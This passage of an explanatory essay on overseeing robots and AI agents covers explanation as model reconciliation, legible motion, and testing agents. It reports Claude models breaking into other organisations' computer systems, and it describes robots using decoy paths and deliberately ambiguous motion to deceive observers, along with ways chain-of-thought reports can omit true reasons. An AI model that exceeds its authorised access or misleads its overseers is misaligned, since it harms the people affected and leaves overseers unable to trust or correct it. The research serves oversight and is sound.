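Call the robot's model R, and the model that the person attributes to the robot H. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. A plan that cannot work in a model has infinite cost there. The robot has something to explain when both of these are true:

C(π, R) = C*(R)

C(π, H) > C*(H)

The first line means that the plan is the best one in the robot's model, and the second that the person can think of a better one. An explanation E is a set of changes to the person's model, and it is *complete* if the plan is then the best one there too:

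C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

In the search robot's model, the best route is the long one, which costs 9, but the commander's model contains a route that costs 5. Once the commander knows about the rubble, the best route in both models costs 9.

The authors want an explanation to show that a plan is the best available, even though the person might be satisfied to know that it works. Their reason is that people usually want to know why one thing happened and not another, so an explanation has to deal with the alternatives. If the commander asks a narrower question, such as "Why not the corridor?", the robot only has to show that its route is better than that one. Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their book that this can shorten the answer, although each answer may lead to a question about another route.

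The robot may leave facts out, but every change it proposes has to agree with its own model. The 2017 paper acknowledges that a planner without this restriction could deceive people. H is only the robot's estimate of what the person believes. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) remarks that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head". PDDL is the language in which researchers write models for planning programs.

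### A commander who is wrong about three things

The search example so far has one difference between the models. Suppose the damage to the building has produced three:

1. Rubble blocks the short corridor.
2. A wall has fallen, opening a shortcut to room A that would cost 7.
3. The floor of the shortcut is impassable.

The robot has detected all three, so the long route at a cost of 9 is still its best plan. The commander knows none of them. Whether the robot's route makes sense depends on which ones the commander learns:

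| Differences the commander knows | Best route in the commander's model | Does the robot's route look best? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor, 5 | No |
| 1 | Long route, 9 | Yes |
| 2, 3, or both | Corridor, 5 | No |
| 1 and 2 | Shortcut, 7 | No |
| 1 and 3 | Long route, 9 | Yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Long route, 9 | Yes |

The 2017 paper defines four types of explanation, and each would tell the commander something different:

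- **Model patch explanation.** This is the full update, so the robot sends all three differences. It is always complete, but it can be very long.
- **Plan patch explanation.** The robot sends only the differences that concern actions in its plan. Here it would send nothing, because all three concern routes it isn't taking.
- **Minimally complete explanation.** This is the smallest set of differences that makes the plan the best one in the person's model. The robot sends only the first, that the corridor is blocked.
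- **Minimally monotonic explanation.** This is the smallest set that will keep the plan looking best whatever other differences the person learns about later. The robot sends the first and third.

The minimally complete explanation works until another crew radios the commander that a wall has come down. The commander now knows about the rubble and the shortcut but not the shortcut's floor, so the robot seems to be ignoring a route that is 2 units better. If the shortcut leads only to room A, and λ is still 2, the commander's probability that the robot plans badly goes back up to 0.83. The commander's belief about the robot is false again, even though the commander's map is now more accurate.

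The minimally monotonic explanation prevents this. It includes the fact that a floor is impassable even if the listener thinks there is a solid wall in front of it, because that fact will matter as soon as they learn they are wrong about the wall.

In this example, the longer explanation contains the shorter one, but that isn't always so. The paper's own example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. A person who doesn't know this will wonder why it tucks in its arm before carrying a block across the room. The shortest explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will look wrong again, because they don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The minimally monotonic explanation consists of two other facts, that driving requires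 a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

### Searching through possible models

To find the shortest complete explanation, the program searches through models that lie between the person's and the robot's:

1. It starts with the person's model and lists every difference from the robot's.
2. It makes a set of new models, each with one of the differences corrected.
3. For each new model, it solves the planning problem and checks whether the robot's plan is now the cheapest.
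4. If so, it stops, and the corrections made so far are the explanation. If not, it corrects one more difference and checks again.

The program tries shorter lists of corrections before longer ones, so the first list that works is the shortest. It saves time by starting with corrections relevant to the robot's plan or the plan the person expects.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the other direction, starting from the robot's model and removing facts to find the largest set of differences that the robot can safely leave unmentioned. If leaving out some set of facts makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip every larger set that includes it. In one group of test problems with ten differences, and so 1,024 possible models, this rule cut the number the program had to examine to between 32 and 128.

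For these tests, Chakraborti and colleagues took three standard planning problems and created the person's model by randomly deleting parts of the action descriptions. In the block-stacking problems, where the two models differed in ten places, the minimally complete explanation contained two or three facts and the minimally monotonic one contained three to five. In the delivery problems, the shortest explanation included four or five of the five differences, so it was little or no shorter than the full update.

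The search can also be very slow. On one of the block-stacking problems, it took 18 seconds with three differences and 6,850 seconds, nearly two hours, with ten. An approximate method that skips the full check was faster on the delivery problems, but on two of them it returned three facts where a complete explanation needed five.

Faster computers will help only to a limited extent, because finding short explanations is computationally hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that deciding whether a short enough explanation exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Roughly, the program has to find a set of facts under which no alternative plan is better, and checking each candidate set requires a second search through the alternative plans.

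### Doing what the person expects

A robot can also avoid puzzling people by changing its plan. An *explicable plan* is one that the robot can carry out and that costs close to the minimum in the person's model, even if it costs the robot more than necessary. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combined the two approaches by having the robot choose a plan and an explanation together. The plan has to be the best one in the person's model after the explanation, and among the combinations that meet this condition, the robot picks the one with the lowest score:

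score = number of facts explained + α × extra cost to the robot

The designer sets α (alpha). A low value makes the robot do what people expect, and a high value makes it follow its own best plan and explain it. A low value might suit a robot with a poor radio link.

Suppose the rubble is the only difference between the commander's model and the robot's, and the robot has a tool for clearing it. Clearing the corridor and driving through has a total cost of 12. The commander sees only the robot's route on the map. Taking the long route and mentioning the rubble scores 1, for one fact and no extra cost. Clearing the corridor and saying nothing scores 3α, because its cost is 3 above the lowest available. The robot will clear the corridor if α is below one third, and otherwise take the long route and mention the rubble.

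In a demonstration, the researchers asked a real robot to photograph a location in a damaged building. With a low α, the robot cleared some rubble, took a path close to the one its supervisor expected, and explained one change to the map. With a high α, it went through a gap left by a collapsed wall and explained three changes. Even the plan closest to the supervisor's expectation needed some explanation, because the expected path no longer existed.

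An explicable plan avoids puzzling the overseer but leaves the false belief in place, which is a serious drawback for the overseer. A commander who sees the robot go down the corridor will assume the corridor was clear all along, and will have no reason to suspect that the rest of the map is out of date. The commander may also wonder why the robot took so long.

### What people did with these explanations

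In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the approach with people in two studies based on a simulated search and rescue mission.

In the first study, 22 people took the role of the robot. The researchers discarded data from another five who had misunderstood the instructions. Each participant saw the true map of a building with a plan drawn on it, next to a teammate's outdated map. For each of 12 plans, they had to mark changes on the teammate's map that would show the plan to be correct and the best available. Twelve participants had no other instructions, and they mostly passed on every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

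Most participants agreed that the map changes were necessary but were less sure that the changes were enough. Many added notes. Some compared the costs of different routes, and some argued against one particular alternative.

In the 2019 version, published under the same title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues predicted that people's explanations would be closer to the minimal kind than to the full update, even if nobody asked them to be brief. The first group's explanations were closer to the full update, perhaps because the maps had few differences and nobody was in a hurry. The researchers also acknowledged that they had primed the participants to mark changes on a map. So the study shows that people can produce explanations of this kind, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted.

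In the second study, 27 people took the role of the commander. Each saw 12 maps and was told that the robot's own map might be different. For each map, the robot proposed a route, and the participant decided whether it was the best one or merely one that worked. They could also ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or pass. Participants gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for an explanation. The researchers also warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting a plan that could not work, although there were no such plans. Each participant received $10 and a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their score.

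The great majority of those who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. On several maps, some participants received a plan patch that showed only that the plan would work, and they usually recognised that it had not shown the plan to be the best. Simply approving every plan would therefore not have produced this result. Most participants also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

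The study included explicable plans and "balanced" plans, which lie between the robot's best plan and the one the person expects. The averages illustrate the trade-off:

| Type of plan | Facts in the explanation | Cost of the plan to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot, with a minimal explanation | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 |

On these figures, avoiding an explanation of two or three facts almost tripled the cost of the plan. The comparison is rough because not every map came with all three types of plan, so some of the difference may come from the maps themselves.

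Participants asked for explanations about as often for balanced plans as for the robot's best plans, since both looked wrong on their maps. They asked less often about explicable plans, but still about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the penalties, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of working out the best route even on a familiar map. The scoring formula for balancing plans and explanations leaves out that effort. These rates are approximate because the paper bases them on 447 cases, but 27 people with 12 maps each would produce only 324.

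The only differences in the second study were in the maps, so no participant had to learn about a robot's goal, its abilities or a rule it had to follow. These may be harder to explain than a blocked passage, which a designer can draw. Every plan would also have worked, so the study could not test whether an explanation helps a commander catch a plan that will fail, which is a large part of an overseer's job.

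The other limit is that the study tested only a robot whose plans always worked. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased during the study, and the researchers counted this in favour of the explanations. More trust was appropriate for this robot, but the same explanations might increase trust just as much in a robot with a faulty map.

### Does the robot know what the person believes, and can the person follow?

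The original method assumes that the robot's model is right, that the robot knows the person's model, and that the person can find the best plan in a model as well as the planner can. The researchers have replied to objections about each assumption, and later work has relaxed all three to some extent.

Chakraborti and colleagues argue that the second assumption is realistic in search and rescue, because the team starts with a shared blueprint of the building. This is reasonable at the start of a mission, but the commander will then hear from other crews, and the robot may not know what they have said. Later methods have the agent look for an explanation that works for every model the person might have, ask the person questions, or learn from people's reactions which information makes a plan understandable. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues proposed the last of these in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*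 (2019).

The assumption about reasoning matters even when the two models are identical. A person can easily compare three routes on a map, but may know every relevant fact about a large building and still not see why one route is the best. Sreedharan and colleagues reply in *Foundations* that the definition can allow for this by treating a plan as explained once its cost is within a small margin of the best plan's. In their book, they accept that people are not perfectly rational but cite the user studies as evidence that the explanations are useful anyway. They also suggest letting people ask about specific alternatives, simplifying the problem, or showing an example of a worse plan. They admit that researchers are still far from an accurate model of how people reason about plans.

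A problem can have several minimal explanations of the same length, which are equally good under the formal definition. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) cites a study in which users valued such explanations differently, which suggests that the definition also misses something people care about.

For some machines, nobody can apply the test of optimality. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) deals with systems that combine separate actions with quantities that change continuously, such as a robot's battery charge. No algorithm can find the optimal plan for every problem of this kind, so the work questions whether explanations need to involve optimal plans.

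The formula also treats an explanation as an edit that turns H into H + E. People may not revise their beliefs so neatly. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) starts from a person who receives information that conflicts with her beliefs, asks for an explanation, and accepts it only if it stands up to scrutiny. She then has to decide which old beliefs to give up. A commander told that the corridor is blocked might correct the map or conclude that the robot's sensors are unreliable.

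### When the robot is wrong

The remaining assumption, that the robot's model is right, is the most troubling for an overseer, who is there partly because the robot may be mistaken. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) defends it on the ground that the robot explains from its own perspective and can reasonably be expected to take its own model to be correct. Sreedharan and colleagues say in *Foundations* that the robot's model "need not be the ground truth", but that a robot can only explain what it believes. If the model turns out to be wrong, a longer dialogue with the person could correct it.

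Suppose the rubble is really a shadow that the robot's sensors have misread. The robot reports that the corridor is blocked, and the commander updates the map. The long route is now the best plan in both models, so the explanation is complete by the formal definition. The commander also correctly believes that the robot took the long route because it thought the corridor was blocked. But the commander has replaced a true belief about the building with a false one. If the robot had instead reported that its sensors detected rubble, the commander would understand its behaviour equally well and might think to check the corridor.

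*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which the person and the robot can correct each other, and neither needs to start with a complete model. The person can interrupt the robot, or the robot can start the conversation when the person does something unexpected. A language model handles the exchange and helps update the robot's model.

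*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. The user asks why the robot cannot do something, such as pick up a mug. A language model then checks the robot's records for whether the robot knows that kind of object, has located one in the room, and has learned the action. It also checks whether any condition is still unmet and whether the robot can in fact do what the user asked. The robot doesn't need a full model of the user's beliefs, because the question reveals what the user expects.

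The user can then disagree. If the robot says it cannot open a drawer because it is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot will change its model. When the robot has failed to detect an object, it may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view.

The researchers tested the system on 40 situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of the cases in which a condition for the action was unmet. Its suggestions for recovering from a failure were right 78% of the time. Many errors came from unusual names in the robot's records. For example, the kitchen cabinet was listed under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes mistook it for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92%. A similar model that was given the camera image but not the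 robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks.

These results measure whether the explanations were correct. Besch and colleagues have not yet studied whether users understand them or find them helpful. The system explains why the robot can't do something, but not yet why one plan is better than another, so it could not explain the search robot's detour.

Letting the user correct the robot introduces a new risk, because the user may be wrong. If the user says that the robot has missed an object, the system first looks for it in the camera image. But if the user and the robot disagree about whether the microwave is open, the system overwrites its own record with the user's statement. Under the same rule, a commander who insisted that the corridor was clear could delete real rubble from the search robot's model and send the robot into the blockage.

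## Third view: make the agent act so that its purpose is easy to read

On the third view, an agent should act so that anyone watching can tell early on what it is trying to do. Otherwise, the overseer may form a false belief and act on it before the agent explains itself. If the search robot took a path that nobody would take to room B, the commander would have no reason to think it was going there, so the robot would not need to send a message.

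Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) formalized this idea in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Robots usually plan the most efficient movement, which works well when they are alone. But people who work beside a robot use its movements to judge what it will do next. The researchers concluded that robots need to plan their motion differently to work smoothly with people.

### Legible and predictable motion

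*Legible* motion lets an observer infer the robot's true goal quickly and confidently. *Predictable* motion is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the difference with handwriting. People try to write legibly for others, but in a diary they use their usual handwriting, as their friends would expect.

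An action is legible if an observer can infer the goal from it, and predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect it. Someone who sees a colleague pour beans into a grinder infers that the colleague wants coffee, while someone who already knows the colleague wants coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder. Legible motion maximises P(goal | path), and predictable motion maximises P(path | goal).

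To plan legible motion, a robot needs a model of how the observer infers its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa use inverse planning, with much the same formula as the commander's calculation. (Their version has no λ, which is the same as setting it to 1.) Because the movement is still under way, the excess cost for each possible goal assumes that the robot will finish by the cheapest route from where it is now. The robot can then score a whole path:

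legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the true goal, and the weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The score is then a weighted average of the probability the observer gives to the true goal, with early moments counting most.

### Two neighbouring targets

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together. The observer considers both cups equally likely at the start, and λ is 1. The arm can reach almost straight for the cup or swing out to the right first. Halfway through the movement, the observer's calculation looks like this:

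| Path | Excess cost, right cup (true target) | Excess cost, left cup | Probability of the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost straight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 55% |
| Exaggerated curve | 0.6 | 2.0 | 80% |

For the straight reach, the weights are exp(−0.2) = 0.819 for the right cup and exp(−0.4) = 0.670 for the left, so the right cup has a probability of 55%. For the curve, the weights are 0.549 and 0.135, which raises that probability to 80%. The curve is a longer way to the right cup, but it would be a very odd way to reach the left one. Only the gap between the two excess costs affects the probability, and the curve widens it from 0.2 to 1.4. Predictable motion keeps the excess cost for the true target as low as possible, so it conflicts with making the target easy to read whenever widening the gap requires a detour.

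Suppose the observer's probability for the right cup at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way is 0.52, 0.55 and 0.75 on the straight path, and 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95 on the curve. The weights at those points are in the ratio 3:2:1, so the straight path scores about 0.57 and the curve about 0.78. Raising the first probability by 0.1 adds three times as much to the score as raising the last one by 0.1.

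Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. This bends the path away from the other target, even though they did not program the robot to exaggerate. But if the true target is the middle one of three, bending either way suggests a wrong target, so the direct path is also the most legible. And if an obstacle is near the path, the planner may steer the robot closer to it than an observer would expect, because this makes the target clearer.

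### How observers read exaggerated motion

Dragan and Srinivasa tested these ideas on 432 people recruited online. They watched videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reached for one of two objects placed close together. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. Others drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it.

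People identified the target better from the legible movements. On a scale that combined speed and accuracy, they averaged 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion, where random guessing would average 2.5. The effect size was small. The path meant to be predictable matched people's expectations better than the legible one for the dot and the person, but not for HERB.

To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object. Each imagined a different path or gave a different reason for it. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another thought HERB would have to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to push against the other object for support. A robot would be wrong about all three if it assumed that everyone expects the shortest path.

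A second experiment tested how far a robot should exaggerate. According to the formula, a wider swing always makes the wrong target less likely, so the formula alone does not rule out absurd paths. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore tested seven upper limits on the path's value under their cost function, with 297 people. Legibility rose as the limit increased to 40 and did not improve beyond that.

They then showed 90 people the first half of a movement and asked for the target. People who saw the most extreme path (a limit of 320) were less confident than those who saw the path with a limit of 40, and were more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object. The formula cannot represent that belief because it divides all the probability among the listed targets. The researchers call the range of acceptable costs a "trust region". They acknowledge that staying within it keeps the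 robot away from paths where their model of the observer fails, but does not fix the model.

These participants only watched. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people work physically alongside a robot and found that legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion.

### Passing a robot in a hallway

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway usually doesn't need to know where it is ultimately going, only which side it will pass on. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared these two kinds of information in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. Their first study had 45 participants, who walked back and forth along a laboratory hallway two metres wide, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot repeatedly came the other way. Each participant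 met five versions of the robot:

| What the robot's motion showed | Competence rating (out of 9) | How early a comfortable pass was assured (seconds before closest approach) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the side that was emerging | 5.75 | 1.63 |
| Passing side, chosen to suit the person's movement | 5.66 | 1.16 |
| Passing side, fixed at random in advance | 5.05 | 1.22 |
| Nothing deliberate | 5.05 | 0.28 |
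| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 |

People sped up and slowed down less when the robot showed which side it would pass on than when it showed its destination. All three passing-side versions had this effect, but only the two that adapted to the person earned higher competence ratings. Some participants complained that the fixed version didn't adapt to them.

The poor result for the destination version is not surprising, because in a hallway the efficient path to one end makes no sense as a path to the other, so legible and predictable motion are the same. The robot drove straight down the middle, showing people a destination they could already infer.

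It is harder to say whether the passing-side versions worked by changing what people believed. Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between versions. The passing-side robots also contributed 18% to 23% of the effort to avoid a collision, compared with 9% for the destination version, so people may have walked more smoothly partly because the robot got out of their way. Goyal and colleagues have some evidence that the signal itself mattered. The fixed version did not take the usual passing side into account and ended up on it only about half the time, yet people still walked more smoothly around it than around the robot that gave no signal.

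Their second study added a distraction. Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They worked with only the two adaptive versions and the one that signalled nothing. The researchers reused the data from the first study for comparison.

Goyal and colleagues use λ in the observer formula to represent inattention. In the example with the cups, raising λ from 1 to 4 lowers the probability the observer assigns to the true target from 80% to 59% on the curve, and from 55% to 51% on the straight path. Distraction should therefore remove most of the advantage of legible motion if that advantage depends on this kind of inference. In the study, however, smoothness improved by about the same amount with and without distraction, although only the version that reinforced the emerging side was significantly better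 than no signal. Ratings of competence and discomfort no longer differed between versions.

The researchers suggest that distracted pedestrians may respond to simple movement cues at the edge of their attention without consciously working out what the robot intends. That would be useful in a hallway but less so for an overseer, who has to know what the robot is doing to decide whether to stop it. The robot also moved at only 0.33 metres per second, about a third of walking pace, so the distracted participants had plenty of time to react.

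### Supervisors who correct a robot

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the overseer's in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm as it made 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. If the robot seemed to be going to the wrong place, the participant could take hold of the arm and guide it. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from these corrections, but it was following a fixed script.

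The robot was either competent, meaning it would have placed 75% of the shapes correctly without help, or incompetent, meaning it would have placed 25% correctly. Its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading. Each of the six combinations had ten people.

Wang and colleagues expected legible motion to help people correct the robot earlier and better judge when a correction was necessary. They found no evidence of either. With the competent robot, people stepped in when about 16% of the path remained if the motion was legible and 14% if it was predictable. With the incompetent robot, they waited until only 4% or 5% remained with either kind of motion.

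The robot's competence made a much bigger difference. People failed to correct 11% of the incompetent robot's mistakes but only 3% of the competent robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections in 10% of the competent robot's successful attempts, compared with 2% of the incompetent robot's. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in as soon as it seems to be going wrong, but give an incompetent one more leeway. Fatigue might also explain the missed corrections, since the incompetent robot made three times as many mistakes, although participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

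With only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from legible motion. It may also have missed one because, in half of the mistakes, the robot was heading for a spot on the workbench rather than a hole, and motion that helps people tell one hole from another may not help them recognise this kind of error. Still, this is the most direct test of whether legible motion helps supervisors intervene, and it does not support the third view.

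### From single movements to whole plans

A robot can also reveal its goal by what it does first. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) extends legibility from the path of an arm to a sequence of actions written in PDDL. For each possible goal, the method compares the cost of the best plan with the cost of the best plan that includes the actions observed so far. The first cost divided by the second is 1 if the actions fit an efficient plan for that goal, and lower if they would waste effort. An exponential formula turns these ratios into probabilities.

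Suppose the search robot needs a lamp for either room but a stretcher only for room A. Collecting both costs the same in either order. If it collects the lamp first, the ratio is 1 for both rooms and the commander learns nothing. If it collects the stretcher first, the ratio is still 1 for room A. For room B, suppose the best plan costs 8 and one that includes fetching the stretcher costs 12, which makes the ratio 0.67. With the formula's temperature (which plays the same role as λ) set at 0.2, the probability of room A rises from 50% to 84%. The robot has made its goal clearer by changing the order of its actions, without raising the cost of its plan.

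Persiani and Hellström found that legible plans were generally less efficient in standard planning problems, and that some problems left much less room for improvement than others. They also point out that the robot has to judge its plan using the observer's model of the robot, which may be wrong. If the commander doesn't know that room B has no casualties, seeing the stretcher won't help them work out the robot's goal.

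*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) covers cases where the observer sees only some of what happens. The robot keeps track of what the observer has seen and works out what they probably believe. It can then choose a route on which the observer will see it, and it can allow for a goal that changes along the way. It can also try to convey an ability or another hidden feature of the situation, if the designer has listed the possible values.

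### Several observers, and hiding a goal from some of them

A robot that can calculate how to reveal its goal can use the same calculation to hide it. Dragan (2015) extended the mathematics of legibility to deception in a doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) describe a motion generator with a single setting that runs from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). They tested it on simulated reaching tasks with two targets, without human observers.

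Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) consider friendly and hostile observers at the same time in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*. Each observer can see part of the area and has a "motive" between −1 and 1. The planner tries to make the robot's path legible to observers with positive motives and illegible to those with negative ones. Illegibility is 1 minus legibility, so it requires no new theory. The robot can mislead a hostile observer by heading for a decoy first, or it can stay out of sight.

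Their simulations show why planning for several observers is difficult. With one friendly observer who could see only part of the area, the path designed to be most legible overall never entered that part, so the observer learned nothing from it. A path planned for this observer scored 0.452, barely better than the 0.440 of a straight line, because staying in view meant moving towards the wrong goals.

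When a friendly and a hostile observer had partly overlapping views, the robot could sometimes satisfy both aims. It raised its legibility to the friendly observer from 0.438 to 0.540 by avoiding the hostile observer's area. But when one observer's view lay entirely inside the other's, misleading the hostile observer also made the path less legible to the friendly one. In the worse of the two cases tested, the friendly observer's score fell from 0.442 to 0.369. The planner was given each observer's position, field of view and whether it was friendly or hostile, and the observers did not move.

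So an overseer can trust motion that seems to reveal a goal only as much as it can trust the system that planned it. A decoy path works because the observer assumes the robot is moving efficiently towards its goal, and legible motion relies on much the same assumption. Yammanuru and colleagues note that an observer might learn to recognise a repeated deception, but the robot could then change its decoy.

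### What the robot is doing, but not why

A robot needs the right model of the observer to move legibly, and the HERB experiment showed how much people's expectations can differ. Dragan and Srinivasa propose that the robot use a person's demonstrations to learn what that person expects, or that people get used to how the robot moves. In their early results, familiarity helped with natural-looking motion but much less with unnatural motion, so they think robots and people may both have to learn.

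The need for a list of goals is harder to remove. Drawing on earlier work, Lepers and colleagues show how to add an option for random behaviour to the list, much like the "unknown model" in the fuller version of the commander's calculation. A robot that tries to keep the probability of this option low has a reason not to exaggerate too much. But the option only represents the observer's sense that something is odd, and can't help them identify an unlisted goal.

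Even when the list is complete, the overseer may learn the goal and still be wrong about the reason for the behaviour. Suppose the search robot takes its long route but keeps well away from the side that leads to room B. This adds 1 to the cost of the route if it is going to room A, and 4 if it is going to room B. With λ at 2 and the same priors as before, the commander's beliefs change as follows:

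| Hypothesis | Ordinary long route | Legible long route |
|---|---|---|
| Room A, corridor open (bad planning) | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Room A, corridor blocked (the truth) | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Room B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The commander now knows the robot's destination but, as with the accurate display, is more confident that the robot has planned badly. The legible route requires the same extra travel whether the corridor is open or blocked, so it cannot help the commander decide between those two explanations.

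A defender of the third view could reply that the robot should make the blocked corridor legible too, by driving up to the rubble, stopping and turning round. A commander who saw this might well guess that something was in the way. But they couldn't rule out that the robot had only just discovered the obstacle, because a robot that already knew about it would have no practical reason to go there. The trip would also use time and battery to convey one fact that the robot could have sent by radio. Persiani and Hellström accept that legible planning has this limit, and that the robot may have to explain the difference when the observer's model differs too much from its own.

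## Fourth view: test the agent instead of relying on its own account

In the first three views, the overseer's evidence comes from the agent or from displays its designers built. On the fourth view, the overseer should check any supposed reason against evidence other than the agent's own account. The researchers who trained the *Amidar* agent did this by removing the enemies from the game.

The commander of the search robot could run a similar test. Suppose the robot has gone past room B, so the commander gives bad planning a probability of 0.80 and a blocked corridor 0.20, as in the earlier calculation. The commander loads their own map, which shows the corridor as open, into a copy of the robot's planning program and orders it to room A. A sound planner will take the corridor every time. Suppose a bad one would take the long route again in four runs out of five. If the copy takes the corridor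 in one run, the probability of bad planning falls to 0.44. If it does so in three separate runs, it falls to 0.03.

Three runs can therefore overturn a belief that watching the robot had strengthened. The commander still doesn't know about the rubble, but now has good reason to think the robot has information that isn't on the map. The calculation assumes that a bad planner's mistakes vary independently from run to run. The test would also miss a fault that appears only in the building, for instance when the battery is low.

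### Flight recorders for robots

Air accident investigators can check a crew's account against the aircraft's flight recorder. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposes that robots should carry a similar device. It would continuously record what the robot's sensors detected and what its control system was doing, so that investigators could work out why the robot behaved as it did.

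Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) worked through an imaginary case in *Robot Accident Investigation*. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her assistance robot wanders about, apparently without purpose. The robot should have called for help when she stopped moving, but it did not. The neighbour might well conclude that the robot had broken down. Its records could show whether it had detected the fall and whether it had tried to call anyone. Investigators would combine these records with interviews of the people involved, and the researchers planned to rehearse the method on staged accidents with volunteers.

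The engineering body IEEE approved a related standard, IEEE 7001, in 2021. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. At one of the middle levels, a user can ask the machine why it just did something. At the next level, the user can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. For accident investigators, the levels range from basic records of inputs and outputs to records of the machine's decisions and the reasons for them.

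How reliable a recorded reason is depends on how the machine produced it. A planning program can log the blocked corridor that made it reject a route, because that fact was a step in its calculation. When a neural network writes a sentence about its decision, that sentence is a *self-explanation*, an AI model's own statement of why it acted, and it may have little to do with how the network decided. A recorder also captures only what happened. The search robot's log could show that it detected the rubble before it turned away, but not that it would have used the corridor had the corridor been clear. Somebody has to replay the situation without the rubble to find that out.

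### Four ways to investigate a language model

Agents built on language models are unusually easy to replay. Their software keeps a transcript of the instructions, the model's reasoning, each action and each result, and investigators can restart the model from any point in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four methods that the company used to find out why its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems:

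| Method | What investigators do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the *chain of thought* | Read the reasoning text that the model wrote before each action | The model may leave out something that influenced it |
| Asking follow-up questions | Cut the transcript off at some point, insert a question as if a person had interrupted, and record the answer | The wording of the question changes the answer |
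| *Resampling* | Re-run the model from a recorded point, often after editing what it sees, and count how often it still takes the action | The edited situation may be unrealistic, and the model may just continue what it was already doing in the transcript |
| *Interpretability tools* | Read the network's internal activity instead of its output | The tools can produce false descriptions or ones that are hard to interpret |

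A model's chain of thought and its answers to questions are useful only if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly. Resampling and interpretability tools do not depend on the model's self-knowledge or honesty. But Anthropic says that in practice it trusts the chain of thought and the answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

This ranking is awkward for the fourth view because the most trusted evidence is written by the agent itself. But the agent's answers can also be part of a test. If a model says an attack would harm real people and then carries it out, the mismatch is informative whether or not the answer was sincere.

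Other language models classified most of the outputs in Anthropic's investigation, and the researchers could not check every classification by hand. They are therefore more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### Anthropic withdraws its explanation

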